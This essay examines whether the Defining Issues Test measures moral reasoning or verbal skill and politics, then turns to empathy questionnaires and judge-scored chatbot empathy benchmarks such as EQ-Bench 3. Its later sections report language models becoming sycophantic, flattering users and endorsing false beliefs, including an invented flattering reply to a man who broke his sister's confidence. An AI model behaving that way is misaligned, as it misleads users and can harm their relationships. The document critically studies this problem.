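Word knowledge or political outlook could also explain high scores on tests of moral reasoning. Psychologists have argued about both explanations since the 1980s, mostly over one questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which researchers have since given to language models. By 1999, the DIT's developers could cite more than 400 published articles in its defense.

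### Kohlberg's stages and interview

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning by interviewing people about invented dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and he has tried every honest way to get a drug that might save her. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their decisions, because either choice can be defended well or badly.

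Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, two at each of three levels. At the preconventional level, people think about rewards and punishments, so they might say Heinz should not steal the drug because he could go to jail. At the conventional level, they appeal to the law or to what others expect of them, so they might say that a good husband would steal the drug or that a good citizen would not. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles for judging laws and norms. Someone might argue that property laws exist to protect human welfare and should give way when a life is at stake. Kohlberg believed that people in all cultures go through the stages in the same order, though many never reach the last one.

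Scoring an interview was slow. Hardly anyone reached the top two stages, which was awkward for Kohlberg because he had defined the whole sequence from the perspective of its highest stages.

### How the Defining Issues Test works

James Rest, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in 1974 as a quicker alternative to Lawrence Kohlberg's interviews. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that Kohlberg compared getting a measure of moral development from a multiple-choice test to turning lead into gold.

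Test-takers read six dilemmas, including Heinz's. After each one they say what the person should do, then rate 12 considerations for importance on a five-point scale and rank the four most important. The considerations are short fragments of an argument, and test-takers have to supply the rest. One for Heinz is "whether a community's laws are going to be upheld", which represents Stage 4. Another is whether it isn't natural for a loving husband to care so much for his wife that he would steal, which represents Stage 3.

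The traditional score, called the P index, uses only the rankings. A test-taker earns 4 points for ranking a postconventional item first, 3 for ranking one second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. Each dilemma is worth up to 10 points and the whole test 60. The P score is the percentage of those 60 points earned. Someone who ranks postconventional items first and third in every dilemma earns 36 points, for a P score of 60. The highest possible score is 95, because not every dilemma has four postconventional items.

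The P index ignores the ratings, and it also ignores what people think of the less advanced items. In 1997 Rest and colleagues proposed a replacement, N2, after studying an ethics program for dental students. By the end of the program the students not only favored postconventional items more but also rejected simplistic ones more firmly. N2 therefore adds a second component to the ranking score:

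1. Take the person's average rating of the postconventional items.
2. Subtract their average rating of the items for Stages 2 and 3, which concern personal interests.
3. Divide the difference by the standard deviation of that person's ratings of all these items, so that people who use the whole scale have no advantage over those who use only part of it.

Two people with the same P score can therefore have different N2 scores. Someone who rates Heinz's risk of going to jail as unimportant will get a higher N2 score than someone who rates every item as very important.

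Some test-takers choose whatever sounds most impressive. To catch them, Rest included meaningless items "written to sound lofty and pretentious" (quoted in Bernardi, Bean and Massey, 2004, *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores*). One item for the Heinz dilemma is "whether the essence of living is more encompassing than the termination of dying". Researchers discard the answers of people who give these items too much weight or whose ratings and rankings conflict. These checks usually remove 5 to 15 percent of a sample.

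The meaningless items detect only people who can't tell them from the real ones. A good reader who picks the real postconventional items because they sound sophisticated will pass. So the check screens out one crude kind of response to style, but it does little to show that a high score reflects moral reasoning rather than verbal skill.

### A scoring key based on a theory

The DIT scores answers with a key based on Kohlberg's theory, whereas the MSCEIT scores them by how many people chose them. In Kohlberg's theory, postconventional reasoning develops last and is better than the earlier kinds. Evidence about people can support the claim that it develops last. *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment* cites an analysis by Davison, Robbins and Swanson, who found that stage scores from the DIT are generally consistent with Kohlberg's order. The claim that postconventional reasoning is better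 needs a philosophical argument, because a way of thinking can be common among older and better-educated people without being right.

Kohlberg took his argument from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that just principles are those people would agree on if they did not know what position they would occupy in society. Many philosophers thought this tied the scale too closely to one disputed theory. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) responded with a looser definition in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*. They replaced the six stages with three "schemas", or general patterns of thought: personal interests, maintaining norms, and postconventional thinking. In their view, people use several schemas at once and gradually rely more on the later ones, rather than moving up one stage at a time as in Kohlberg's model.

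They define postconventional thinkers as people who base moral obligations on ideals that others can share and examine, and who expect the rules themselves to be fair to everyone. Nearly all modern moral philosophers fit this definition, including conservatives and libertarians. Nietzsche does not, and neither does anyone who believes that duty comes from God's will and is beyond human scrutiny. Such believers are likely to score low however carefully they reason. The definition also weakens a popular argument for the test, that doctoral students in moral philosophy get high scores, because we would expect this result if the scoring key gives credit for assumptions that most modern philosophers share.

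Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that his theory favored men. She argued that it ranked impartial justice highest and undervalued reasoning about care and responsibility to particular people, which she associated with women. If this bias affected DIT scores, women should score lower than men, but they do not. Rest and colleagues reported that gender explains less than 0.5 percent of the variance, and Bernardi and Arnold found in 1997 that women scored significantly higher.

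Gilligan also objected to what the scale leaves out, and equal averages do not address that objection. The DIT's personal interests schema includes both Heinz's fear of jail and his love for his wife, and a test-taker who ranks either one first gets no points. Rest and colleagues largely accept this limit. They distinguish "macromorality", which concerns laws, institutions and cooperation among strangers, from "micromorality", which concerns how people treat those around them. They claim only that the DIT measures macromorality, so a high score is not meant to show that someone is kind, loyal or considerate.

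### The seven criteria

Rest and his colleagues did not rest their case on any single correlation. They set out seven results that a valid test of moral judgment should produce, which amounts to a nomological network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl recommended. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, a paper that introduced a revised version of the test, summarize the findings for the original:

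| Criterion | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Scores differ by age and education | Education accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the variance in mixed samples |
| Scores rise over time in the same people | Students gain about 0.80 standard deviations between their first and last years of college |
| Scores correlate with related cognitive measures | Correlations in the 0.60s with comprehension of moral arguments |
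| Scores rise after moral education | Gains of 0.41 standard deviations after discussion of dilemmas, against 0.09 in comparison groups |
| Scores are linked to behavior and professional decisions | Statistically significant results for 32 of 47 measures |
| Scores predict political attitudes and choices | Correlations typically between 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Scores are reliable | Reliability in the high 0.70s or low 0.80s |

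Few tests in this field have such a record. One study cited by Bernardi and colleagues also provides some evidence of agreement across methods. It found a correlation of 0.75 between DIT scores and scores from Kohlberg's own interview.

Still, a good vocabulary test would meet several of the same criteria. Vocabulary grows with age and schooling, correlates with the comprehension of difficult arguments, and can be measured reliably. Verbal ability is harder to use as an explanation for the gains after moral education, because a few weeks of discussing dilemmas should not improve general verbal ability much. However, the discussions could make postconventional arguments more familiar.

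Rest and colleagues tried dozens of ways of scoring the same answers and adopted N2 because it generally did best on these criteria, one of which was correlation with support for civil liberties. N2's good results in those data therefore partly reflect how it was chosen. The *DIT2* paper reports a fairer test, with 200 new participants ranging from ninth graders to graduate students. N2 scores on the revised test correlated at 0.69 with level of education, compared with 0.62 for P scores on the original, so the improvement held up in new data.

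### Verbal ability

In 1991 the psychologist David Lykken asked whether the findings about moral stages would still hold if researchers controlled for verbal intelligence. His reason, quoted in Cohn and Westenberg's *Intelligence and Maturity*, was that "intelligence tends to be correlated with everything". The Defining Issues Test (DIT) is especially open to this concern because it requires the reading level of at least a 12-year-old, and its cryptic items make sense only to people who can fill in the missing argument.

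*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 percent of intellectual ability. On the Defining Issues Test (DIT), these adolescents scored well above their peers of average ability and also above college freshmen four or five years older. The researchers examined a range of psychological variables that might explain the higher scores, and verbal ability appeared to be the reason. They could not confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from verbal ability, and advised anyone studying moral reasoning to include a verbal test.

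The comparison with freshmen is hard to reconcile with the view that the score reflects moral maturity gained through experience. It is less of a problem for Kohlberg's followers, who regard moral reasoning as a form of cognition and can reply that bright children simply develop it sooner. Sanders and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the DIT, because they looked for information in the scores beyond verbal ability and did not find it. But they looked within a narrow range of very high ability, so their result does not rule out a distinct construct in the wider population.

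The test's defenders replied with broader evidence. In 1999 Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry reviewed more than 20 studies and concluded that DIT scores predict the outcomes in the seven criteria beyond what verbal ability or general intelligence predict. In 2009 Thoma, Derryberry and Narvaez again defended the distinction between DIT scores and verbal ability, this time using social and political outcomes. Research on a related construct gives them some support. Jane Loevinger, who developed a test of "ego development", or personal maturity, thought psychologists should ask whether each test was "anything more than a poor test of general intelligence". Cohn and Westenberg collected analyses of Loevinger's own test and found that in 94 percent of them, scores were significantly related to the outcome after controlling for intelligence.

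Together these results make it unlikely that the DIT measures only verbal ability. They show less clearly how much else it measures, because a result that remains significant after controlling for intelligence may reflect intelligence that an unreliable test missed. Some of the findings hold after such controls, which partly answers Lykken's question, but a researcher who reports DIT scores without a verbal measure can't tell how much of the difference between two people's scores reflects moral reasoning.

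### Answering as someone else

Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone raised a different objection in 1983. They noticed that people on the political left tend to get higher P scores than people on the right. Kohlberg's followers took this to mean that advanced moral reasoning leads people toward liberal views. Emler and his colleagues thought the score simply reflected those views, and called moral reasoning and political attitudes "by and large one and the same thing" (quoted in Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*).

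One experiment tested a prediction of Kohlberg's theory that people can lower their scores on purpose but not raise them, because they can't understand reasoning above their own stage. Students completed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) once as themselves and once as a person with a different political outlook would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a left-wing radical. They must have recognized at least some of the postconventional items, so a lack of understanding could not fully explain their original scores.

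Other researchers have obtained mixed results with the same method. In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) gave a measure of moral reasoning to 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture. They answered from their own perspective and from a contrasting one, and the results supported Emler's interpretation. Fisher and Sweeney's 1998 test of 112 American accounting students also supported it. Scores rose when students answered as an "extremely liberal" person and fell when they answered as an "extremely conservative" one. A repeat with 137 students gave similar results.

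Bernardi and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with 115 accounting students. Liberals scored slightly lower than conservatives, and neither role changed scores significantly. They suggest that Fisher and Sweeney misclassified people by using a seven-point political scale on which only the middle point counted as moderate. Their own data do not support this explanation, because they found no effect even when they grouped their students the same way. The samples more likely explain the difference. Bernardi and colleagues tested first- and second-year students with low scores, and only about a fifth were liberals, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. *DIT scores and political ideology*, an earlier conference paper (Bean, Bernardi and Massey, 2001), reports a similar failure with 98 students. Both samples came from three private institutions in the same part of the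 United States and may overlap, so it would be unwise to count them as independent.

The defenders have a better reply in experiments in which researchers asked people to look good but did not mention politics. In a 1975 study by McGeorge, people who tried to "fake bad" lowered their DIT scores, but those who tried to "fake good" did not raise them. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high principles of justice would, and they could not raise their scores either, as the cognitive theory predicts.

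A third study by Fisher and Sweeney, published in 2001, helps reconcile the two sets of results. They divided 221 accounting students into two groups. One took the DIT as usual, and liberals scored higher than moderates and conservatives. The experimenters told the other group that the test measured moral judgment and asked them to identify the statements designed to represent its highest level. In this second group, the gap between liberals, moderates and conservatives disappeared. Conservatives scored higher than those who took the ordinary test, and liberals scored somewhat lower, though the evidence for the difference among liberals was weak.

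The usual gap between these students therefore seems to have come from what they considered important, not what they could recognize. Emler and his colleagues made their claim about adults, and it can be true even if many 13-year-olds score low because the items are too hard for them to understand. The same low score could then reflect limited understanding in a schoolchild and a considered preference in a conservative adult.

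Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, accept that people can change their scores by adopting a role, but argue that this is not direct evidence about the test's validity. That is a fair defense of a questionnaire about preferences. Extraverts can answer a personality questionnaire as if they were shy, and psychologists do not conclude that it fails to measure extraversion. The defense is weaker for an ability test, since people cannot solve harder equations by pretending to be mathematicians. If the DIT measures which considerations people prefer, the role-playing results do little to undermine it, but a low score would not show that someone is incapable of postconventional reasoning.

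### Why the developers expect a political correlation

Rest and his colleagues treat the test's correlation of 0.40 to 0.60 with political attitudes as evidence for its validity. A person who moves from maintaining norms to postconventional thinking begins to question authority and ask whether established practices serve the ideals behind them. They argue that such a person will usually find liberal positions more appealing, so a test that showed no relation to politics would be suspect. They compare moral judgment and political outlook to height and weight, which are correlated but different. They also point out that both left and right have crude and sophisticated forms, and that rejecting the established order is not enough to count as postconventional.

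Their argument is coherent, but Emler's account also predicts this correlation, so the correlation alone can't settle the dispute. Its size offers some help, since a correlation of 0.40 to 0.60 means that the two measures share only 16 to 36 percent of their variance. If both had a reliability of 0.80, the corrected correlation would be 0.50 to 0.75, and the shared variance 25 to 56 percent. This is too low for two measures of the same thing, but high enough to distort a comparison between a liberal group and a conservative one.

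Narvaez and colleagues tried to separate the constructs by testing whether the DIT could predict differences in opinion that political and religious outlook could not. They recruited 96 members of two churches in the same Minnesota neighborhood, one liberal and one conservative. Participants took the DIT, placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, completed a measure of religious fundamentalism, and gave their views on 40 statements about human rights issues such as free speech, abortion and religion in schools. DIT scores correlated at 0.65 with support for civil liberties, and still helped predict it after the researchers controlled for politics and religion. The three measures together explained 62 percent of the variation. Education could not explain the result, because the conservative congregation had more schooling but lower DIT scores. A second study, of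 62 students, found much the same pattern.

A single question is a crude measure of political outlook. In the church sample, answers to it correlated at −0.58 with support for civil liberties and at −0.47 with DIT scores. By a rough calculation, political outlook could account for the whole 0.65 correlation between DIT scores and support for civil liberties only if the question's reliability were as low as 0.42, since 0.58 × 0.47 / 0.42 is about 0.65. With a reliability of 0.70, a correlation of about 0.44 would remain after controlling for political outlook. Political outlook is therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, even allowing for measurement error.

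A more serious problem is that the outcome, agreement with statements about civil liberties, is itself political. The inventory's author had kept the 30 controversial statements because they best separated a group known for defending civil liberties from one that defended them selectively. Narvaez and colleagues even decided against measuring political outlook with policy questions, because these would have been too similar to the outcome. They showed that the DIT predicts political opinions better than a political label does alone, but we would also expect this if the DIT measured political opinions in more detail than the label.

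A Dutch study, *Does moral reasoning represent sociomoral structure or political ideology?*, addresses the objection more directly, using ten political scales, each with several questions, that covered cultural and economic issues. In a representative sample of 2,520 young people and a second sample of 210 university students, factor analysis separated moral reasoning from political ideology, and the political scales together predicted only a minor part of the DIT scores. This is strong evidence against the claim that the two are the same. However, the students' DIT scores were unrelated to how consistently they evaluated the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers used as a sign of structured moral thought.

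The church and student studies controlled for political outlook but did not test verbal ability, while the 2009 study of verbal ability used social and political outcomes. A skeptic could therefore argue that the DIT improves on verbal tests because of its political content, and on political labels because it also measures verbal ability. Ruling this out would require a study that controlled for both verbal ability and political outlook and used the DIT to predict something other than political opinion.

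## Empathy ratings, personality and conversational style

Many people can change their scores on the Defining Issues Test by answering as someone else would. They have even more control on most empathy questionnaires, where they describe themselves. In studies of chatbots, a person or another model usually rates the replies. Neither method requires correctly identifying what anyone feels, so people can score higher for being cheerful and chatbots for having a pleasant style.

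### What people report about their own empathy

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for at least three things. Cognitive empathy is recognizing or working out what someone else thinks or feels. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's emotion, such as sadness at a friend's sadness. Compassionate empathy is concern for the other person and a wish to help. A con artist may read a victim accurately without feeling any concern, and a friend who is overwhelmed by someone's grief may be of little help to them.

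Even cognitive empathy has competing definitions. *The Psychometric Assessment of Empathy*, which introduces the Perth Empathy Scale questionnaire, defines it as inferring and recognizing other people's emotional states, but notes that others define it as taking their perspective. The psychologist Mark Davis thought a good scale should measure the cognitive and emotional sides of empathy separately, and built the Interpersonal Reactivity Index to do so, as Raimondi (2023) describes. On its 28 items, people report, for example, how readily they adopt someone else's point of view. Of its scales, empathic concern is the closest to compassionate empathy.

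Such questionnaires assume that people know how empathetic they are. Murphy and Lilienfeld tested this assumption for cognitive empathy in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019), which combined 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-ratings had a correlation of only about 0.10 with performance on tasks that required people to infer what others think or feel, which means they explained about 1 percent of the variation. Ratings of *affective* empathy predicted performance about as well. Self-ratings of cognitive empathy therefore failed both of Campbell and Fiske's requirements, because they barely agreed with tests of the same construct and agreed with them no better than ratings of a different construct did.

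Tasks such as the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test may be partly to blame for the low correlation, but their unreliability alone can't explain it. Correcting for reliabilities of 0.70 for the questionnaires and 0.80 for the tasks would still give a correlation of only about 0.13. A better defense of the questionnaires is that they are about what people usually do, whereas the tasks test what people can do, and someone who reads others well may seldom bother. The questionnaires may therefore measure something real about people's habits or self-image, but researchers can't use them in place of a test of skill.

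### Trait emotional intelligence and personality

Questionnaires on trait emotional intelligence cover more than empathy. The most comprehensive, the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue), has 153 items on 15 facets, which include empathy and the perception of emotions but also happiness, optimism, self-esteem and assertiveness. Emotion Researcher's *Emotional Intelligence* quotes an item from one of these questionnaires, "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others", which few people would want to disagree with.

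Personality psychologists already measure much of this with the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability). People who score high on one trait tend to score somewhat higher on the others, and some psychologists call what the five share the general factor of personality. *Overlap Between the General Factor of Personality and Emotional Intelligence* (Van der Linden, Pekaar and colleagues, 2017) combined 142 data sources covering 36,268 people to test how closely this factor matches emotional intelligence. The factor correlated at about 0.85 with trait emotional intelligence and at 0.28 with ability emotional intelligence. For the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue), the researchers could not get a usable statistical model until they treated the questionnaire and the general factor as identical.

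The results for the Wong and Law Emotional Intelligence Scale suggest that format is part of the reason. Wong and Law based the scale on Mayer and Salovey's ability theory, but people who take it describe their abilities instead of being tested on them. Its correlation with the general factor was about 0.56, twice the figure for ability tests. The questionnaire and the tests also differ in content, so format may not explain the whole gap.

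Psychologists disagree about what the general factor is. Some think it reflects social effectiveness, a real tendency to behave in ways that other people value. Others think it mostly reflects a tendency to give flattering answers, and point out that it shrinks when researchers reword the items to sound more neutral. Van der Linden and colleagues favor the first view. They cite studies in which the general factor predicted how popular pupils were with classmates, how many new customers salespeople attracted and how often people had been arrested, and argue that flattering answers should not predict any of these outcomes. Their own data could not settle the disagreement because they included no measure of the tendency to give such answers. K. V. Petrides, one of these colleagues, created the TEIQue and receives royalties from its commercial use.

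Both views give little reason to treat trait emotional intelligence as a separate construct. If the general factor is social effectiveness, personality questionnaires were already measuring it, and if it is self-flattery, the TEIQue measures self-flattery too. Van der Linden and colleagues also point out that the lower figure for ability tests doesn't prove that those tests measure something distinct, since a flawed test could produce it too.

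Employers have had a practical reason to ignore the overlap, because self-reported emotional intelligence seemed to predict job performance very well. An influential 2010 estimate put the correlation at 0.47. In *Why does self-reported emotional intelligence predict job performance?* (2015), Joseph and colleagues revised it to 0.29, using supervisors' ratings of performance. They also found that seven familiar measures together accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in questionnaire scores (a correlation of 0.79): conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, general mental ability, ability emotional intelligence, confidence in one's own abilities, and self-rated performance. After they controlled for all seven, the link between the questionnaires and job performance fell to practically zero (−0.02).

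The controls were severe. Someone who really is good with people may also rate their own performance highly, so controlling for that rating could remove some of what the questionnaire gets right. The result shows that the questionnaires predict performance through things that psychologists can measure separately. It does not show that emotional skill is useless at work, because ability emotional intelligence was also among the controls. *Emotional intelligence and job performance* (Grobelny, 2021) defends the use of emotional intelligence measures at work as valid and ethical, citing their correlation with performance. That correlation is not in dispute, but it does not show incremental validity.

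The best evidence that trait emotional intelligence predicts outcomes beyond personality comes from Andrei, Siegling and colleagues (2016), in *The Incremental Validity of the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue)*. They pooled 105 estimates from 18 studies and found that the TEIQue explained an average of 6 percent more of the variation in outcomes than personality and other measures did alone. But it added only about 1 percent in studies that measured personality with more than 60 items. This would be expected if the TEIQue mostly filled gaps left by short, unreliable personality measures. For instance, in a study of 323 students in Cyprus, it added 3 percent to the prediction of grades after controls for reasoning ability and the Big Five, but the personality questionnaire had only ten items.

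A further problem was that about 94 percent of the analyses used another questionnaire as the outcome, often one about happiness, stress or life satisfaction, and the TEIQue itself contains questions about happiness. Andrei and colleagues, who include Petrides, also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Where they could tell which parts of the TEIQue were responsible for the results, these were mainly well-being and self-control. The part that contains empathy and the perception of emotions rarely contributed.

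### How a chatbot gets an empathy score

Few researchers ask a chatbot to describe its own empathy. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a message from someone with a problem, who may be real or invented.
2. A rater reads the reply. The rater can be the person who wrote the message, a stranger, a clinician or a judge model, which is a language model used to score the answers of another.
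3. The rater applies a rubric, such as a scale from "not empathetic" to "very empathetic".
4. The researchers average the ratings, or count how often each chatbot's reply beat another's.

The best-known study of this kind is by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*. They gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that a physician had answered on Reddit. Licensed health professionals compared the answers without being told who had written them, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6 percent of evaluations. They rated 45.1 percent of its answers "empathetic" or "very empathetic", compared with 4.6 percent of the physicians'.

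These differences are large, but the chatbot's answers were also longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, so their brevity is weak evidence of how they treat their own patients. Longer physician answers earned higher empathy ratings, though still lower than the chatbot's, so length probably explains only part of the gap. The raters were professionals judging how empathetic the answers looked to them, and nobody asked the patients who had written the questions whether they felt understood.

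Judge models also favor longer replies. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split a reply's win rate in comparisons into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and the amount of information in the reply, which does. The division is useful because a reply needs some length to show that its writer has understood a complicated situation, but a rater who gives credit for every additional sentence will also reward padding.

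Formatting and polish have similar effects on human raters. LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous replies from two models and vote for the better one, reported in 2024 that its ranking changed when it controlled for length and formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Correct spelling and tidy paragraphs may show that a person took time and care, but a language model produces them by default. A rater who has learned to read them as signs of care will tend to overrate a model.

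Empathy ratings also depend on who raters think wrote the reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed this. Those who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings. The label mattered most for replies that emphasized caring about the recipient or sharing their feelings.

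Since the text was the same, the label must have changed the ratings by changing what people believed about the writer. People may reasonably care whether anyone shares their feelings or chose to spend time on them, and they cannot tell this from the wording of a reply alone, so the effect need not be bias. Hiding the label, as Ayers and colleagues did, removes the effect. This works well for comparing texts, but not for predicting how patients will feel about a chatbot when they know it is one. It also leaves open whether the writer has affective or compassionate empathy.

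### Warmth and agreement

Most people consider warmth part of empathy, so a good rubric should give it some credit. But a model can become warmer while getting worse at other things a distressed person needs. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original on questions that had correct answers. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and their errors included bad medical advice and support for conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard capability tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

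xAI's Grok 4.1 followed a similar pattern. According to heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*, xAI concentrated on style, personality and helpfulness in training the model, and its score on the emotional intelligence benchmark EQ-Bench rose from Grok 4's 1,206 to 1,586. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that xAI's own measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning mode on and 0.23 with it off. A new release changes many things at once, so this comparison can't show that the training for warmth caused the sycophancy. It does show that a model can score much higher on an emotional intelligence benchmark while becoming more sycophantic.

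Researchers first studied sycophancy mainly as agreement with factual mistakes. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to social sycophancy, in which a model protects the user's self-image, for example by reassuring users who are in the wrong or accepting a doubtful assumption in their question. Across 11 models, replies did this 45 percentage points more often than human replies, both on ordinary requests for advice and on stories in which other people had judged the writer to be at fault. When given a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models told both parties they were in the right in 48 percent of cases.

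An empathy rubric can miss the difference between support and flattery. In an invented example, a man writes that his sister has stopped speaking to him because he told their parents she had lost her job. He says he only wanted to help and asks whether she is overreacting. A supportive reply says that being shut out must hurt when he meant well, points out that the news was hers to tell, and suggests a short apology without excuses. A flattering reply also says that being shut out must hurt, but it praises him for caring so much about his family and says that his sister is taking her stress out on him and will come around if he gives her time.

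A rater marks each reply out of 20 on four criteria:

| Criterion | Supportive reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses empathy | 15 | 18 |
| Has a warm tone | 14 | 18 |
| Shows insight into the people involved | 17 | 12 |
| Gives practical help | 16 | 14 |
| **Total** | **62** | **62** |

The totals are equal because the flattering reply gains seven points for sounding kind and loses seven for weaker insight and advice. A real rater might not notice the weaknesses, because people who like one thing about a reply tend to rate it higher on everything else. The man himself might find the flattering reply more insightful because it agrees with him.

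Researchers can distinguish the two replies without asking which feels better by rewriting the story from the sister's point of view and submitting it again. A model that gave the supportive reply for good reasons should still hold that the news was hers to tell. A flattering model will now tell the sister that her brother betrayed her trust and that she owes him nothing. Cheng and colleagues made this comparison, and the same design would work for any benchmark built on personal conflicts.

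### EQ-Bench 3 and other judge-scored tests

xAI used a benchmark by Samuel Paech, who published its third version, EQ-Bench 3, in 2025. The original compared a model's answers with a key, whereas in EQ-Bench 3 a judge model assesses responses to longer, more realistic material. In most scenarios, the tested model role-plays a conversation of several turns, for example about parenting, a relationship or a dispute at work. Before replying, it must state what it and the other people think and feel, and afterward it discusses its performance. In other scenarios, it analyzes a transcript of people talking.

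A judge model, by default Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, can score the results in two ways. In the first, it scores each scenario on several criteria, and the program converts the scores to a scale of 0 to 100. In the second, it compares two models' transcripts of the same scenario and decides which is better on each criterion and by how much. The program uses these comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On the usual Elo scale, Grok's gain of 380 points would mean winning about nine out of ten comparisons against its predecessor, but this is only a rough guide because EQ-Bench counts the size of each win and rescales the ratings.

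The EQ-Bench leaderboard bases its Elo ratings on eight criteria, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight, social dexterity, and "appropriate validation and/or challenge". The last is a good safeguard because it allows the judge to mark down a reply that agrees when it should not. The leaderboard also reports separate scores for qualities such as "warm" and "compliant", which do not count toward the rating. These qualities can still affect it, since a judge that favors a warm tone may give a warm reply more credit for empathy. The published scores allow a simple check. If the Elo ratings correlated with "warm" or "compliant" across models, and hardly at all with "insight", that would be a reason to doubt the benchmark. The check would be imperfect because the same judge produces all the scores, so some of the correlation would be method variance.

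Paech's program shortens replies before comparing them to reduce the influence of length, but usually leaves them whole when the judge marks them individually. He warns that a single judge may be biased, and says that the benchmark measures how well a model handles social and emotional scenarios according to a consistent judge, without aiming at an absolute definition of emotional intelligence. The project also publishes an analysis of bias and experiments on repeatability. Repeatability matters, but a judge can be consistent because it always prefers the same style.

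Adding more judges has a similar limitation. If the scores of any two judge models correlate at 0.50, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of five such judges as (5 × 0.50) / (1 + 4 × 0.50), or about 0.83. However, the formula treats everything the judges share as signal. If all five give higher scores to long, warm replies, the average will reflect that tendency more reliably than any one judge's scores do. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, five language models using the same rubric are closer to a single method than to five separate ones.

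Judge models may also favor their own writing. Researchers still disagree about how much of this is bias, because a strong model's replies may deserve high marks. The instructions for EQ-Bench include a sample comparison in which Mistral Medium 3 judges itself against Mistral Large and wins 83.7 points to 76.8. The example is only meant to illustrate how to run the program, and readers can't tell from it whether Mistral Medium 3 gave better replies or favored a familiar style.

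The missing evidence is agreement with people, especially those receiving the replies. A newer benchmark, AttuneBench, collects it by having users report how they felt at each turn of a conversation and which reply they preferred. *Introducing AttuneBench* reports that 5 of the 11 models tested ranked replies, on average, in the opposite order to people's preferences. Mistral Large was the best at predicting which behaviors users wanted, with a score of 0.827, but it picked the reply a user preferred only 51.7 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

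These models were guessing one user's preference rather than applying a rubric, so the result does not prove that they would be poor judges for EQ-Bench. But it is risky, given this result, to assume that a judge model's opinion can substitute for the recipient's. AttuneBench also uses a judge model to rate the tested models' own replies, but bases its overall score on measures that come from people. AttuneBench advises against relying on that score because different models lead on different measures.

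### When perceived empathy is the right target

A defender of these ratings can reply that the recipient's impression is what matters. Someone who writes to a chatbot after a bereavement wants to feel less alone, and knowing whether the chatbot would pass an emotion recognition test may not help them. On this view, a rating of perceived empathy directly measures the outcome, much as a patient's report is the best measure of pain.

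*Therapist Empathy and Client Outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and how well their clients did. Ratings of how empathetic the therapist seemed predicted the outcome better than tests of how accurately the therapist read the client. If the same is true of chatbots, a developer who wants to help people in distress has good reason to measure perceived empathy, and might learn less from a test with an answer key.

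But the argument applies only to ratings by recipients, made under the conditions in which they will use the chatbot. It does not apply when a clinician rates an anonymous reply on Reddit, or when Claude rates a scene that no one lived through. The argument also does not show that a high rating is evidence of cognitive empathy. The makers of a companion chatbot could truthfully report that users feel understood, but to claim that the chatbot understands its users, they would need to show that it correctly identifies what those users think and feel, even when the users would rather it did not.

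Replies that people rate highly can also have bad effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The man in the invented example might likewise give the flattering reply the highest rating and still not be speaking to his sister.

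## Emotion and ethics benchmarks that rise with general capability

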